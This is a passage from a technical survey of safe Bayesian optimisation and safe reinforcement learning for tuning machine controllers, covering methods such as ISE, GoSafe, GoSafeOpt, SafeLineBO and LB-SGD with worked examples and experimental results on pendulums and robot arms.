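Both SafeOpt and StageOpt choose the listed policy with the widest interval. A wide interval means the model's predictions for that policy are uncertain, but running it may reveal little about whether other policies are safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) therefore directly measures how much running a policy would reveal about the safety of others.

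For any policy *z*, the model gives a probability *p* that *z* is unsafe. The doubt about its safety is the entropy

*H*(*z*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when *p* is one half. The algorithm, ISE (information-theoretic safe exploration), considers every pair of a certified policy *a* and any policy *z*. It calculates how much a run of *a* would reduce *H*(*z*) on average over the possible results, and runs the *a* from the pair with the largest reduction. It does not need *L* or a separate list of expanders.

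In the one-measurement example from the previous section, the learner has run policy 0 and measured *g* = 2, and with β = 2 it has certified policies up to 0.82. The entropy for policy 2's safety is 0.67, so the policy is about as likely to be safe as unsafe. By Bottero and colleagues' formula, running policy 0.8, near the edge of the certified set, would reduce that entropy by about 0.11 on average, while repeating policy 0 would hardly change it.

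Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with StageOpt's expansion stage by running 100 experiments on each of 100 random safety functions of two parameters. All the algorithms certified policies using only the model, so *L* affected only StageOpt's choice of expanders. ISE certified at least as much of the domain as StageOpt for every value of *L* they tried, but it did about as well as the SafeOpt-style rule that finds expanders with the model instead of *L*. Most of ISE's advantage in this test therefore seems to come from dropping *L* rather than from measuring information.

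A second test shows why *L* matters. The safety function was *g*(*a*) = exp(−*a*) + 0.05, which rises steeply to the left and approaches the safety threshold to the right without reaching it. If *L* was too low, StageOpt treated almost every certified policy as a possible expander and ran experiments on the left, where they were unlikely to extend the set. If *L* was too high, StageOpt soon found no expanders on the right and stopped expanding there.

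The information rule has a clearer advantage when some policies give noisier measurements than others. ISE accounts for the fact that a noisier run gives less information, while the width of an interval for *g* doesn't reflect how noisy the next measurement will be. Bottero and colleagues tested this on a function with two identical peaks on opposite sides of the starting policy, with ten times the noise variance on one side. Averaged over 70 runs, ISE got closer to the peak value than the StageOpt-style methods, which were more likely to get stuck near the start.

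ISE only explores. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* adds optimisation by combining ISE with max-value entropy search. In each round, the combined algorithm, ISE-BO, calculates how much running each certified policy would reveal about the safety of other policies and about the best achievable performance. It then runs the policy with the highest value on either measure. This works best when *f* and *g* have similar scales, so comparing unlike quantities is still partly a problem. The calculation is also harder than SafeOpt's because it searches over pairs of policies, which doubles the number of parameters to search.

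Bottero and colleagues first proved only that, if the certified set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually vanishes. The later paper proves a guarantee comparable to SafeOpt's. For a finite set of candidates, ISE-BO eventually certifies every policy that is safely reachable under ISE-BO's own model-based definition, and it learns the value of the best one to any desired accuracy.

On the 50 random problems described earlier, ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally well, whether or not safety was separate from performance. They also violated safety about equally often, and hundreds of times less often than unrestricted max-value entropy search. ISE-BO did better on a function built to be difficult, where the only route to the best policy passed through a region barely above the safety threshold. SafeOpt was slow to get through this region unless *L* was well chosen.

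Safety depended much more on how well the model fit than on the choice of algorithm. When Bottero and colleagues tested ISE and StageOpt on random functions drawn from the model, at most 0.05% of each algorithm's experiments were unsafe on average. When they used the algorithms to explore a three-parameter controller for a simulated cart that balances a pole, 5.5% of ISE's experiments and 5.0% of StageOpt's broke the safety limit. Both eventually certified the controller's whole safe set at a similar speed. All these tests used a constant β of 2, far below what the theorems require.

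## How can the search reach safe policies cut off from the starting set?

SafeOpt, StageOpt and ISE run only policies already certified as safe, so they cannot reach a safe region unless a chain of certified steps leads to it. GoSafe and its successor GoSafeOpt can reach such cut-off regions. They test uncertified policies while monitoring the machine's state, and switch to a backup policy before the machine becomes unsafe.

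### Why safe settings form separate regions

Separate safe regions arise even in simple control problems. Suppose a controller multiplies one sensor reading by a gain *k* and feeds the result back to the machine. If the machine is linear, disturbances die out when every root of a certain polynomial has a negative real part. For an invented machine with three state variables, that polynomial might be

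λ³ + (*k* + 2)λ² + (*k* + 2)λ + (8*k* + 1).

For gains of zero or more, all the coefficients are positive, and the standard test for a cubic then requires (*k* + 2)² > 8*k* + 1. This simplifies to (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) > 0, so the machine is stable for gains below 1 and above 3 but not in between. An engineer who starts at 0.5 and raises the gain gradually will reach the unstable range before the stable gains above 3.

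Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019) prove in *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* that a single gain of this kind has at most half as many stable intervals as there are state variables, rounded up, so three state variables allow at most two. With several gains and restrictions on how they may vary, the number of stable regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, according to *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019). If the controller uses the whole state and every gain is free, the stabilising gains form a single connected region. Tuning only a few parameters in a fixed type of controller keeps the search small but can split the safe region.

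The search does not always benefit from reaching a second region. *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2021) proves that stabilising controllers with an internal state form at most two regions. A change of coordinates turns each controller in one region into an equivalent controller in the other, so a search confined to either region can still find a controller as good as any in the other.

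### Why SafeOpt cannot cross the gap

The expansion rule stops at a gap because the safety margin runs out. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) shows that certifying policies with a Gaussian process alone has a similar limit, because with the usual kernels, measurements give almost no information about distant policies.

Li and colleagues calculate how far certification can reach in an example with ten measurements, a noise variance of 0.01, β = 2 and a fitted model length scale of about 0.13. If the measured values fall within a normal range, no policy more than 0.56 from the nearest measured policy can be certified. The example's two safe regions are more than 0.7 apart, so the search never finds the second. The proof holds however the algorithm chooses its experiments, so a better selection rule would not help.

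Learning the dynamics does not remove the problem either. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) presents a method that models the dynamics as it explores, but notes that the method cannot discover safe policies if reaching them requires running possibly unsafe ones.

### Watching the state during a run

On many machines, a run can be interrupted before it ends. The earlier argument that no safe learner could test policies 7 to 10 assumed that every run has to continue to the end. But a robot arm heading for a wall passes through harmless states first, and a computer that measures those states can intervene. *GoSafe* (2021), by Baumann, Marco and colleagues, extends SafeOpt by using such interventions.

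Cutting the power may not be safe, since a balancing robot would fall over and a drone would drop. The computer instead switches to a backup policy already known to keep the machine safe from its current state. The learner therefore needs a record of which policies are safe from which states.

This requires measuring the state throughout the run, so the experiment is no longer a pure black box that returns only a performance score and safety scores. The dynamics can remain unknown, because the learner needs only a limit on how far the state can move between measurements, not a prediction of where an untested policy will take the machine.

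Engineers also use backup policies in model-based control. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2023) combine several backup policies to identify a region of states that a learner can explore safely. They then train another backup policy to enlarge that region, and demonstrate the method on an inverted pendulum. According to Sukhija and colleagues, such methods need a model of the dynamics, either given or learned.

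Li and colleagues point out that GoSafe also assumes the machine approaches danger slowly enough for the switch to happen first. So it cannot help with a medical treatment that causes an irreversible reaction as soon as the patient receives it.

### GoSafe: learning backups from many starting states

SafeOpt checks whether a policy is safe from one fixed starting state. GoSafe uses *g*(*a*, *x*), the lowest safety value during a run of policy *a* from state *x*. If *g*(*a*, *x*) is at least zero, *a* is a valid backup for *x*.

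The algorithm begins with ordinary SafeOpt from the usual starting state. It then starts runs from other states to learn more backups, using an expansion rule that covers both policies and states. A certified pair (*a*, *x*) certifies another pair (*a′*, *x′*) if

*l*(*a*, *x*) − *L*ₐ · |*a* − *a′*| − *L*ₓ · (|*x* − *x′*| + μ) ≥ 0.

Here *l*(*a*, *x*) is the lower bound on the safety value, *L*ₐ is the constant previously called *L*, *L*ₓ limits how fast safety can change with the starting state, and μ allows for rounding states to a grid.

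This stage can sometimes connect separate safe regions without any risky run. Suppose policies 5 to 7 bring an arm too close to a wall from the usual starting position but are safe from a position farther away. GoSafe can certify policies 5 to 8 one after another from the farther position, then keep using policy 8 while moving the starting position back to the usual one in small steps.

When these steps yield nothing more, GoSafe starts a global search. It runs uncertified policies from states for which it has a backup, and switches to a backup if the state reaches the edge of the region the backups cover. If a run finishes without a switch, the policy is safe from that starting state, and the earlier steps resume from there.

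Baumann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every experiment is safe and GoSafe eventually comes within ε of the best policy it can reach in these ways. That policy is the best safe policy overall if running it never takes the machine to the edge of the largest region that backups can cover.

### The pendulum experiment

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm that rotates horizontally. The controller had to balance the pole upright, and GoSafe tuned two of the controller's gains. A run was safe if the pole and the arm each stayed within 90° of their target angles.

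The first 20 experiments used SafeOpt and found the best policy in the initial safe region. The next 100 explored other starting states to learn backups. During the global search, most runs came too close to the edge of the known safe states and had to switch to a backup. Eventually one run finished without switching and revealed a second safe region, where SafeOpt found a slightly better policy. The pole never fell, even when the researchers repeated the whole procedure.

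The researchers also tried constrained expected improvement, which permits some unsafe experiments. In two runs it found policies about as good as GoSafe's after only 28 and 18 experiments, but with 10 and 7 failures. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the safety requirement, because they gave this method a length scale ten times as long so that it would explore faster. Still, avoiding failures clearly took many experiments here, with more than 100 extra for a small improvement over SafeOpt. That could be worthwhile on a fragile machine, but hardly on a pendulum that can fall without damage.

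### Why GoSafe does not scale

GoSafe learns its backups through experiments on combinations of policies and starting states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten values for each variable, two policy parameters and two state variables give 10,000 combinations. The hand of a robot arm has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity, so with two policy parameters there are 100 million combinations. One experiment can certify neighbouring combinations, but the growth is still exponential.

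The method also has to put the machine into each chosen starting state, which is difficult without a model of the dynamics, particularly if the state includes a velocity. Storing a grid of states takes a lot of memory, and GoSafe's original switching rule assumes the computer can monitor the state continuously. Sukhija and colleagues give these as reasons for developing GoSafeOpt.

### GoSafeOpt: free backups from every run

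GoSafeOpt starts every run from the same state. In its first, local stage, it chooses certified policies by SafeOpt's rule. It also records the states that each run passes through and uses them as backups, so it needs no extra runs to find them.

This relies on the Markov property, that the machine's future depends on its present state and the commands it receives, not on how it reached that state. Suppose a run under policy *a* was safe and passed through state *x*. If another policy later brings the machine to *x*, switching to *a* will reproduce the rest of that safe run. So *a* is a backup for every state in that run. A ten-second run with 100 measurements per second gives about 1,000 states with a known backup, while GoSafe's first stage would have learned about only the starting state.

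The recorded state has to include everything that affects what happens next. If it contains the position of a robot's hand but not its velocity, a hand moving towards a wall looks the same as one moving away. A backup that is safe in one case could cause a collision in the other. The argument also assumes that the machine is deterministic, since random disturbances could change the rest of the run.

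### Why the constraint has to concern the worst moment

When safety depends on the worst moment of a run, the lowest value in the rest of the run cannot be below the lowest value in the whole run. The lower bound *l*(*a*) for a run from the usual start is therefore valid for every state recorded during that run, though it is often cautious. If the arm passes 1 cm inside its safety limit at the beginning and then moves far from the wall, the algorithm still uses a margin of at most 1 cm for the later states.

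This argument fails for an accumulated cost. In the earlier electric car example, the backup was safe in its own run because it had reached the same place using no more than 3 kWh, but the tested policy has already used 6 kWh.

### The switching rule

The local stage ends when the certified set has stopped growing and the relevant confidence intervals are all narrower than ε. GoSafeOpt then begins global exploration by running the uncertified policy with the widest safety interval. Each time it measures the state *x*, it looks for a recorded backup policy *a*ₛ and state *x*ₛ for which

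*l*(*a*ₛ) ≥ *L*ₓ · (|*x* − *x*ₛ| + Ξ),

where Ξ is the farthest the state can move before the next measurement. With several constraints, the same backup has to satisfy the condition for all of them. If there is such a backup, the run continues. Otherwise the algorithm switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin, *l*(*a*ₛ) − *L*ₓ · |*x* − *x*ₛ|, and keeps it for the rest of the run.

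Suppose the nearest backup has a safety margin of 0.5, *L*ₓ is 1 and Ξ is 0.1. The run may continue as long as the distance plus 0.1 is at most 0.5, so the limit is a distance of 0.4. In this example the state moves steadily away from the backup state:

| Measurement | Distance from the backup state | Guaranteed margin if the backup takes over | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | continue |
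| 2 | 0.39 | 0.11 | continue |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.02 | switch |

At the third measurement the state is past the limit of 0.4, but switching to the backup is still safe. The run continued after the previous check only because the distance was at most 0.4. The state can have moved by at most 0.1 since then, so the distance is at most 0.5 and the backup's safety value is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the algorithm let the run continue past this measurement, the distance could reach 0.58 before the next one, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

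The machine is also safe between measurements. The backup's safety value from any state is the lowest value over a run that begins there, including the value at that first state. As long as this value is at least zero, the state must be safe, even while the untested policy is still in control.

Less frequent measurements make the rule stricter. If the state could move 0.2 between measurements, the limit would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, and if it could move more than 0.5, this backup would never allow a run to continue. Measurement errors also make the rule stricter. If each recorded state may be wrong by 0.05, the two errors can add up to 0.1, so with Ξ = 0.1 the limit again falls to 0.3. Sukhija and colleagues prove a version of the rule that allows for such errors, with a small additional probability of failure.

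During a run, the computer only has to calculate distances to recorded states, because the lower bounds are already available. This makes the rule fast enough for machines with many state variables, but the engineer has to know *L*ₓ and Ξ. Sukhija and colleagues suggest estimating Ξ cautiously from a simulator, a physical model or experiments with the initial safe policy.

### Finished runs and fail sets

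If a global run finishes without switching to a backup, every check found a suitable backup, so the machine was safe throughout. GoSafeOpt adds the tested policy to the certified set with a lower bound of zero, adds the results to its model and records the visited states as new backups. It then returns to local exploration.

In the eleven-policy example, the local stage certifies policies 0 to 4. If a global run of policy 9 then finishes without a switch, local exploration can expand from policy 9 and find policy 10, the best one.

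A switch does not prove that the tested policy was unsafe, because its run may have entered a harmless area for which the algorithm had no backup. GoSafeOpt keeps two fail sets, one for the policies it interrupted and one for the states where it intervened, so that it does not immediately repeat the same run.

After learning more backups, GoSafeOpt checks those stored states again. In the numerical example, it intervened at a distance of 0.48 from a backup state with a margin of 0.5. Suppose a later run passes within 0.2 of the same place and provides a backup with a margin of 0.4. The rule now requires a margin of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so GoSafeOpt removes the policy from the fail set and can try it again. The search ends when the certified set has stopped growing and every uncertified policy is in the fail set.

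### What the theorems guarantee

The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine stays safe at every moment of every experiment, including those in which a backup takes over. It requires SafeOpt's usual assumptions about the starting set, the functions and the noise, as well as valid values for *L*ₓ and Ξ, and constraints on the worst moment of each experiment. Global exploration does not increase δ when the state measurements are exact, because the switching rule uses the same confidence intervals as the local stage.

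Sukhija and colleagues call a policy discoverable at iteration *n* if ordinary step-by-step expansion, with measurements accurate to ε, could reach it from some of the policies certified by then. The optimality theorem also requires the best safe policy to be discoverable at some finite iteration. If it is, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the recommended policy eventually performs within ε of it.

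With SafeOpt, a policy that is not discoverable at the start never becomes discoverable. GoSafeOpt can make it discoverable by finding a new region. The best policy becomes discoverable if some uncertified policy can complete its run without triggering a switch and local expansion from that policy can reach the best one. The uncertified policy does not have to be good itself.

An engineer usually can't check this condition in advance. Sukhija and colleagues argue that it often holds because good policies tend to pass through states similar to those that other safe policies visit. This is plausible when an arm must follow a fixed path, since all reasonable controllers keep it near that path. It is less likely if the best policy takes a quite different route, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. The algorithm would remain safe, but it would have no backups along the new route and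 would keep interrupting the run.

GoSafe explores states more thoroughly than GoSafeOpt, so it may find backups that GoSafeOpt lacks and may interrupt fewer runs. Sukhija and colleagues suggest that a hybrid could collect backups without extra runs and also start some runs from new states.

### Results in simulation

Sukhija and colleagues first tested GoSafeOpt on a simulated Franka arm that had to move its hand quickly to a target. They tuned two policy parameters and ran each algorithm 20 times, with 200 experiments per run. An exhaustive search, which would have been impractical on a real arm, showed that the safe policies formed separate regions.

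SafeOpt never found the second region and barely improved on its starting policy. GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the best performance the exhaustive search had found. The choice of starting policy made the difference between the algorithms particularly large, because that policy was already close to the best in the first region.

On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's experiments were safe (roughly four failures in 4,000), compared with 100% of SafeOpt's. All the failures occurred during local exploration, so the switching rule did not cause them. In the 2022 preprint, Sukhija and colleagues reported that the failures occurred in the second region and suspected that the safety function was not smooth there. The published 2023 version no longer gives this explanation beside the result, but its appendix confirms that the functions in this task were not smooth.

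Bad luck probably doesn't explain the failures. The experiments used a confidence multiplier of 4, so if the Gaussian model were correct, a certified policy would be unsafe less than once in 30,000 times. SafeOpt's perfect record is little evidence about its safety in the second region, because it never went there. Sukhija and colleagues expect it would have failed similarly if it had started there.

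In a harder simulated task, with four policy parameters and seven state variables, the arm had to follow a path as fast as possible without straying too far from it. Here GoSafeOpt was compared with SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for larger numbers of parameters. Neither algorithm ran an unsafe experiment in 20 repetitions, and GoSafeOpt found considerably better policies. Constrained expected improvement performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but ran more than fifteen unsafe experiments on average.

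### Results on a real robot arm

In the hardware trial, the arm had to follow a path past a wall. Three parameters set its stiffness in three directions, relative to the manufacturer's values. Each could range from 0 to 1.2, and the search started with all three at 0.6. Sukhija and colleagues ran GoSafeOpt and SafeOptSwarm three times each, with 50 experiments per run.

Neither algorithm violated the safety limit. In one global experiment, the tested policy drove the hand towards the wall, and the switching rule triggered a backup that moved it away. GoSafeOpt's final policies performed considerably better than SafeOptSwarm's. They also followed the path more accurately than the manufacturer's settings. Their stiffness in the two directions along the path was 1.2, the highest value allowed, so a stiffer controller might have done better.

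Sukhija and colleagues could not show that this task had separate safe regions. GoSafeOpt may have found the better policy by jumping ahead within a single region that SafeOptSwarm would eventually have explored. Such a jump is still useful when only 50 experiments are available. The safety evidence is encouraging but limited, because only global experiments tested the switching rule and most of GoSafeOpt's 150 experiments were probably local. It started with local experiments, run in blocks of up to 20, and ran at most five global ones between blocks.

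The experiments also used a simplified version of the algorithm that switched between local and global exploration after a fixed number of experiments instead of completing the local stage first. To save computation, it kept only some of the recorded states and used two fixed distance limits, a longer one for backups with a large safety margin and a shorter one for those with a small margin. Suitable limits preserve the safety guarantee, but Sukhija and colleagues set theirs using the model's kernel, a simulator and controlled tests on the arm instead of calculating them from *L*ₓ and Ξ.

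Dividing the experiments between the local and global stages is partly a matter of judgement. In a one-parameter test with two safe regions, Sukhija and colleagues found that GoSafeOpt improved faster with five local experiments before each global stage than with ten. With only one local experiment followed by up to ten global ones, the search got stuck at a poor policy. Global exploration depends on the backups that local exploration collects, so starting it too early wastes experiments on runs that the algorithm has to interrupt.

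### Later methods

Some reinforcement learning methods also use backup policies. Wendl and colleagues explain that their method, SOOPER, and an earlier one called SAILR treat a switch to the backup as the end of the episode. This lets them train the learner to avoid situations that require a switch. GoSafeOpt instead keeps a list of the interrupted policies and tries them again when it has better backups.

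Li and colleagues reach separate safe regions without interrupting any runs. Their method uses data from a related task, such as a simulation or an earlier machine of the same type. A joint Gaussian process estimates how similar the two tasks are, and if they are very similar, the method can use the old data to certify a distant region as safe on the new machine. Because it doesn't rely on intervention, it could also suit systems that fail too suddenly for a backup to help. They developed it mainly to learn an accurate model within the safe region, but note that SafeOpt's selection rule could replace theirs when the aim is to find the best policy.

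In their illustration, the joint model certifies the second safe region that an ordinary Gaussian process could not reach, but the safety functions for the old and new tasks share a large oscillation and differ only in a small added term. If an older machine had a safe region where the new one does not, its data could lead the algorithm to certify an unsafe policy, with no backup to take over.

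## Can the method handle policies with many parameters?

SafeOpt becomes hard to use once a policy has more than about three parameters. Variants of it, and a related method that follows the local slope, have handled 10 to 48, mostly by exploring less of the safe region. Neural-network policies can have hundreds of thousands. To train those with any promise of safety, researchers have had to learn a model of the dynamics and accept a safety limit that holds on average rather than in every run.

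### Why SafeOpt stops at a few parameters

SafeOpt checks every candidate policy in each round. With 100 values per parameter, a grid has 10,000 candidates for two parameters and 10¹² for six. At a million candidates per second, each round would take a hundredth of a second for two parameters and more than eleven days for six. Using only ten values per parameter reduces the six-parameter grid to a manageable million candidates, but neighbouring candidates may be too far apart for SafeOpt to certify that one is safe based on another. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) write in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* that the grid makes SafeOpt difficult to apply to more than three parameters.

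The number of experiments can grow just as fast. Suppose one experiment gives the model useful information across a fifth of each parameter's range. Covering the whole range then takes 25 experiments for two parameters and 15,625 for six, which would take 54 days at five minutes each. A lucky search could stop much sooner, but SafeOpt has to expand in many directions because any of them could lead to the best policy. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) warn in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that for most common kernels the number of experiments may depend exponentially on the number of parameters. They add that computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

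### Policy parameters and state variables

A complicated machine does not always need a policy with many parameters. SafeOpt models safety as a function of *a* alone, so a search over two gains has two dimensions however many state variables the robot has. In Stenger and colleagues' cart-and-pole example, the standard controller has four gains, one for each state variable, but the search tunes only one. A neural network policy can have thousands of weights even when the machine has only two state variables.

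If a method also learns the dynamics, the number of state variables matters too. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, start from a known safe control and learn how the state is distributed over time under other controls. For *n* state variables and *m* control parameters, their theory requires smoothness (roughly, the number of derivatives a function has) greater than both *n*/2 and (*m* + 1)/2. With two state variables, it must exceed 1.5 for two parameters and 24.5 for 48 parameters. Their test used a two-dimensional simulated system.

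### One line at a time

SafeLineBO, the method of Kirschner and colleagues, replaces one high-dimensional search with a series of one-dimensional searches. It draws a straight line through the best policy found so far, runs SafeOpt on the policies along that line, moves to the best of them and draws a new line in another direction. With 100 candidates on each line, a round involves 100 checks, however many parameters the policy has. The new direction can be random, change a single parameter or follow an estimate of the slope. All the lines can share one Gaussian process, so results from earlier lines remain useful.

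SafeLineBO runs only policies that SafeOpt has certified, so it keeps SafeOpt's safety guarantee under the same assumptions. But it may miss the best reachable policy. Suppose the safe policies form a U, with the starting policy at the top of one arm and the best policy at the top of the other. The straight line between them crosses unsafe policies. SafeOpt could reach the best policy through the bottom of the U, but SafeLineBO won't move to the policies there if they perform badly.

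Kirschner and colleagues prove rates of convergence only for problems without safety constraints. Near a well-behaved optimum, with the squared exponential kernel, doubling the number of parameters requires about eight times as many experiments for the same guaranteed accuracy. For the search as a whole, the number of lines that must be searched to guarantee a given accuracy still grows exponentially with the number of parameters that affect performance. Halving the bound on the remaining gap to the optimum takes about 23 times as many lines with ten such parameters, and about 740,000 times as many with 40.

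In simulated tests with two, six and ten parameters, SafeLineBO clearly outperformed SafeOpt and SafeOptSwarm. Kirschner and colleagues also used it to tune the Swiss Free Electron Laser, an accelerator that produces X-ray pulses. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the pulse energy was higher than at the experts' previous setting, and SafeLineBO had kept it above the required minimum. They also report a successful run with 40 parameters, but according to the caption, that run used LineBO, the version without the safety rule.

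These tests suited the method because the safety limit was always a minimum level of performance. The best policy so far was therefore also the farthest from the limit, which made it a good place to start a new line. The laser also has a limit on lost electrons, but the system that monitors these losses was unavailable.

Usmanova and colleagues tried a harder case, in which the best policy lies on the safety limit. Close to the limit, only a narrow range of directions is safe and also improves the policy, and a random line is less likely to fall within that range when there are more parameters. LineBO performed poorly on this problem with 10 and 20 parameters, but worked well again when they moved the limit away from the best policy.

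### Searching without a grid

SafeOptSwarm searches all the parameters at once but replaces the grid with a swarm of moving points. Each point moves towards the position it has found that would be most useful for the next experiment, and towards the most useful position that any point has found. The search takes place on a computer using the Gaussian process's predictions, and only the policy it selects is run.

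If that policy passes the confidence-interval test, the usual safety argument applies. But the swarm may miss a policy that a full check would have chosen, so SafeOpt's proof of near-optimality no longer holds. Usmanova and colleagues call SafeOptSwarm a heuristic for slightly higher dimensions and ran it with three and four parameters. On one test problem, SafeOpt took 4 seconds of computing time with two parameters, while SafeOptSwarm took 114 seconds with three and 213 with four. Part of the increase came from the number of constraints, which rose from four to eight.

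Fiedler and colleagues designed LoS-GP-UCB for "moderately high-dimensional problems". It keeps the safety rule of their earlier algorithm, LoSBO, which needs only a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound. Under that rule, each measurement certifies as safe every policy within some distance of the tested one, so the certified set consists of overlapping balls and the algorithm can describe it without a grid.

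Those balls cover very little of the space when there are many parameters. If every parameter ranges from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.2 covers 13% of the space for two parameters and about one part in four million for ten. The safety rule still holds, but far more of the space remains to be certified. In 2025 Fiedler and colleagues still listed versions for high-dimensional problems as ongoing work.

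### Shrinking the problem first

A rough simulator can rule out most of *A* before the first real experiment. *Opening the Black Box* presents SafeOpt-HD, which finds regions likely to contain good policies by running a genetic search in simulation, repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates. A safe optimiser such as SafeOpt then searches only those regions. The test policy had 48 parameters and controlled a quadrotor's position.

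An error in the simulator should affect performance rather than safety, because the safe optimiser still has to certify each policy it runs. If the simulator wrongly discards the region containing the best policy, the search will never find that policy. Discarding regions also leaves gaps between the remaining candidates, so SafeOpt-HD generates extra candidates to fill the gaps.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) compresses the parameters instead. Its algorithm, HdSafeBO, searches a lower-dimensional space that preserves the distances between policies, which matters because all these methods infer safety from nearby policies. HdSafeBO is meant for systems such as humanoid robots, for which the usual lower confidence bound can be too cautious to allow any progress, so the algorithm explores more optimistically and aims for a high probability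 of safety.

### Small steps behind a barrier

Another approach is to improve the current policy in small safe steps, without a model of the whole parameter space. Usmanova and colleagues do this with LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent). It estimates the direction in which the policy improves fastest, takes a short step that way and repeats. To keep away from the safety limits, it climbs a modified objective:

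*B*(*a*) = *f*(*a*) + η Σᵢ ln *gᵢ*(*a*).

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as *gᵢ*(*a*) approaches zero, which creates a barrier at each safety limit. The positive number η sets its strength. The direction of steepest increase is

∇*B*(*a*) = ∇*f*(*a*) + η Σᵢ ∇*gᵢ*(*a*)/*gᵢ*(*a*),

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes, one for each parameter. Take the robot arm whose hand must keep its distance from a wall, and let η = 0.1. The weight on increasing the hand's clearance is η/*g*, which is 0.03 when the hand is 3 cm inside its safety limit and 2 when it is 0.05 cm inside.

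A long step could still jump over the barrier. LB-SGD therefore limits the length *s* of each step so that, for every constraint,

*s* ≤ *gᵢ*(*a*) / (2|θᵢ| + √(*gᵢ*(*a*) *Mᵢ*)).

Here θᵢ is the slope of *gᵢ* in the direction of the step, and *Mᵢ* is an upper bound on how fast that slope can change. A step that satisfies this rule uses at most half of the current safety margin.

Suppose the margin is 3 cm, the step reduces it at a rate of 1 cm per unit, and *M* is 3. The longest permitted step is 3/(2 + 3) = 0.6. Over that step, the slope reduces the margin by 0.6 cm and the worst possible curvature reduces it by another 0.54 cm, so at least 1.86 cm remains. With a margin of only 0.03 cm, the longest step would be 0.013.

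LB-SGD has to estimate the margin and the slopes from noisy experiments, so it uses a lower confidence bound for the margin and an upper one for the slopes. To estimate the slopes, it compares the results of running the current policy and random neighbours. These neighbours could be unsafe too, so a similar formula limits how far they can be from the current policy.

Usmanova and colleagues prove that every experiment, including those with neighbours, is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The engineer must supply a starting policy with some safety margin and valid bounds on the slopes and on how fast they change. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) points out that the guarantee depends on following the prescribed rules for step size and sampling as well as on the barrier.

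For *d* parameters, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of *d*²/ε⁷ experiments, with about 1/ε³ steps of *d*²/ε⁴ experiments each. Going from 2 to 20 parameters multiplies the bound by 100, while a grid with 100 values per parameter would grow by a factor of 10³⁶. But halving ε multiplies the bound by 128. High accuracy requires many experiments partly because the formula for ∇*B* divides by *gᵢ*, which magnifies measurement errors near a safety limit. SafeOpt's bound grows much more slowly as ε shrinks, so SafeOpt may be the better choice for two or three parameters.

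LB-SGD also finds only a local optimum, a policy that no small safe change would improve much. SafeOpt, by contrast, can cross a stretch of poor policies to reach a better one in the same safe region.

In tests with four parameters, LB-SGD needed fewer experiments than SafeOptSwarm and LineBO on one problem, and did about as well as LineBO on another. With 20 parameters, LB-SGD took 3 seconds of computing time and LineBO took 17 minutes. The four-parameter problem on which LB-SGD needed fewer experiments had very little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 on an objective with values around 1. Kirschner and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.2 in their tests. The low noise favours LB-SGD, which Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge is sensitive to noise and may need many measurements per step.

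### Neural networks and average cost

Usmanova and colleagues also used LB-SGD to train a neural network with about 588,400 parameters to steer simulated robots from camera images. Estimating the slopes by changing one parameter at a time would take more than half a million experiments for a single step.

Reinforcement learning can avoid this because the policy's formula is known, even though the dynamics are not. If the policy chooses its actions partly at random, an algorithm can calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered the probability of the actions taken. It then shifts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. One batch of runs gives a rough estimate of the slope for all the weights.

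Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a safety limit to this procedure. After each batch, it searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to stay within the limit. It also keeps the new policy close to the old one, because predictions made from the old policy's runs are reliable only for similar policies.

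CPO limits only the expected total cost, because its theory compares the average costs of the old and new policies. The expected cost may still exceed the limit by an amount that grows with the permitted policy change, and errors from using a finite batch add to the excess.

CPO was an early method for training neural-network policies under an explicit safety limit. Usmanova and colleagues later tested it on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They trained it for 10 million steps on each of two simpler robots and 100 million on a more complex one, but its final policies exceeded the limit in every task.

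For their own network, Usmanova and colleagues ran LB-SGD inside a learned model of the dynamics. They first trained the robot on an easier task with a larger goal area, which gave them a safe starting policy for the harder one. When the task changed, LB-SGD kept the average cost within the limit for all three robots, while a standard method for constrained problems exceeded it. LB-SGD's final performance was slightly lower than the standard method's. The safety theorem did not cover this test, because errors in the learned model bias the estimates of cost and slope.

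### Learning the dynamics from safe policies

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) bases its safety argument partly on a learned model. The algorithm still starts from a safe set *S*₀, but the Gaussian process now predicts the machine's next state from its current state and the action taken. The model's uncertainty therefore depends on the state and action variables, so adding weights to the policy does not increase it.

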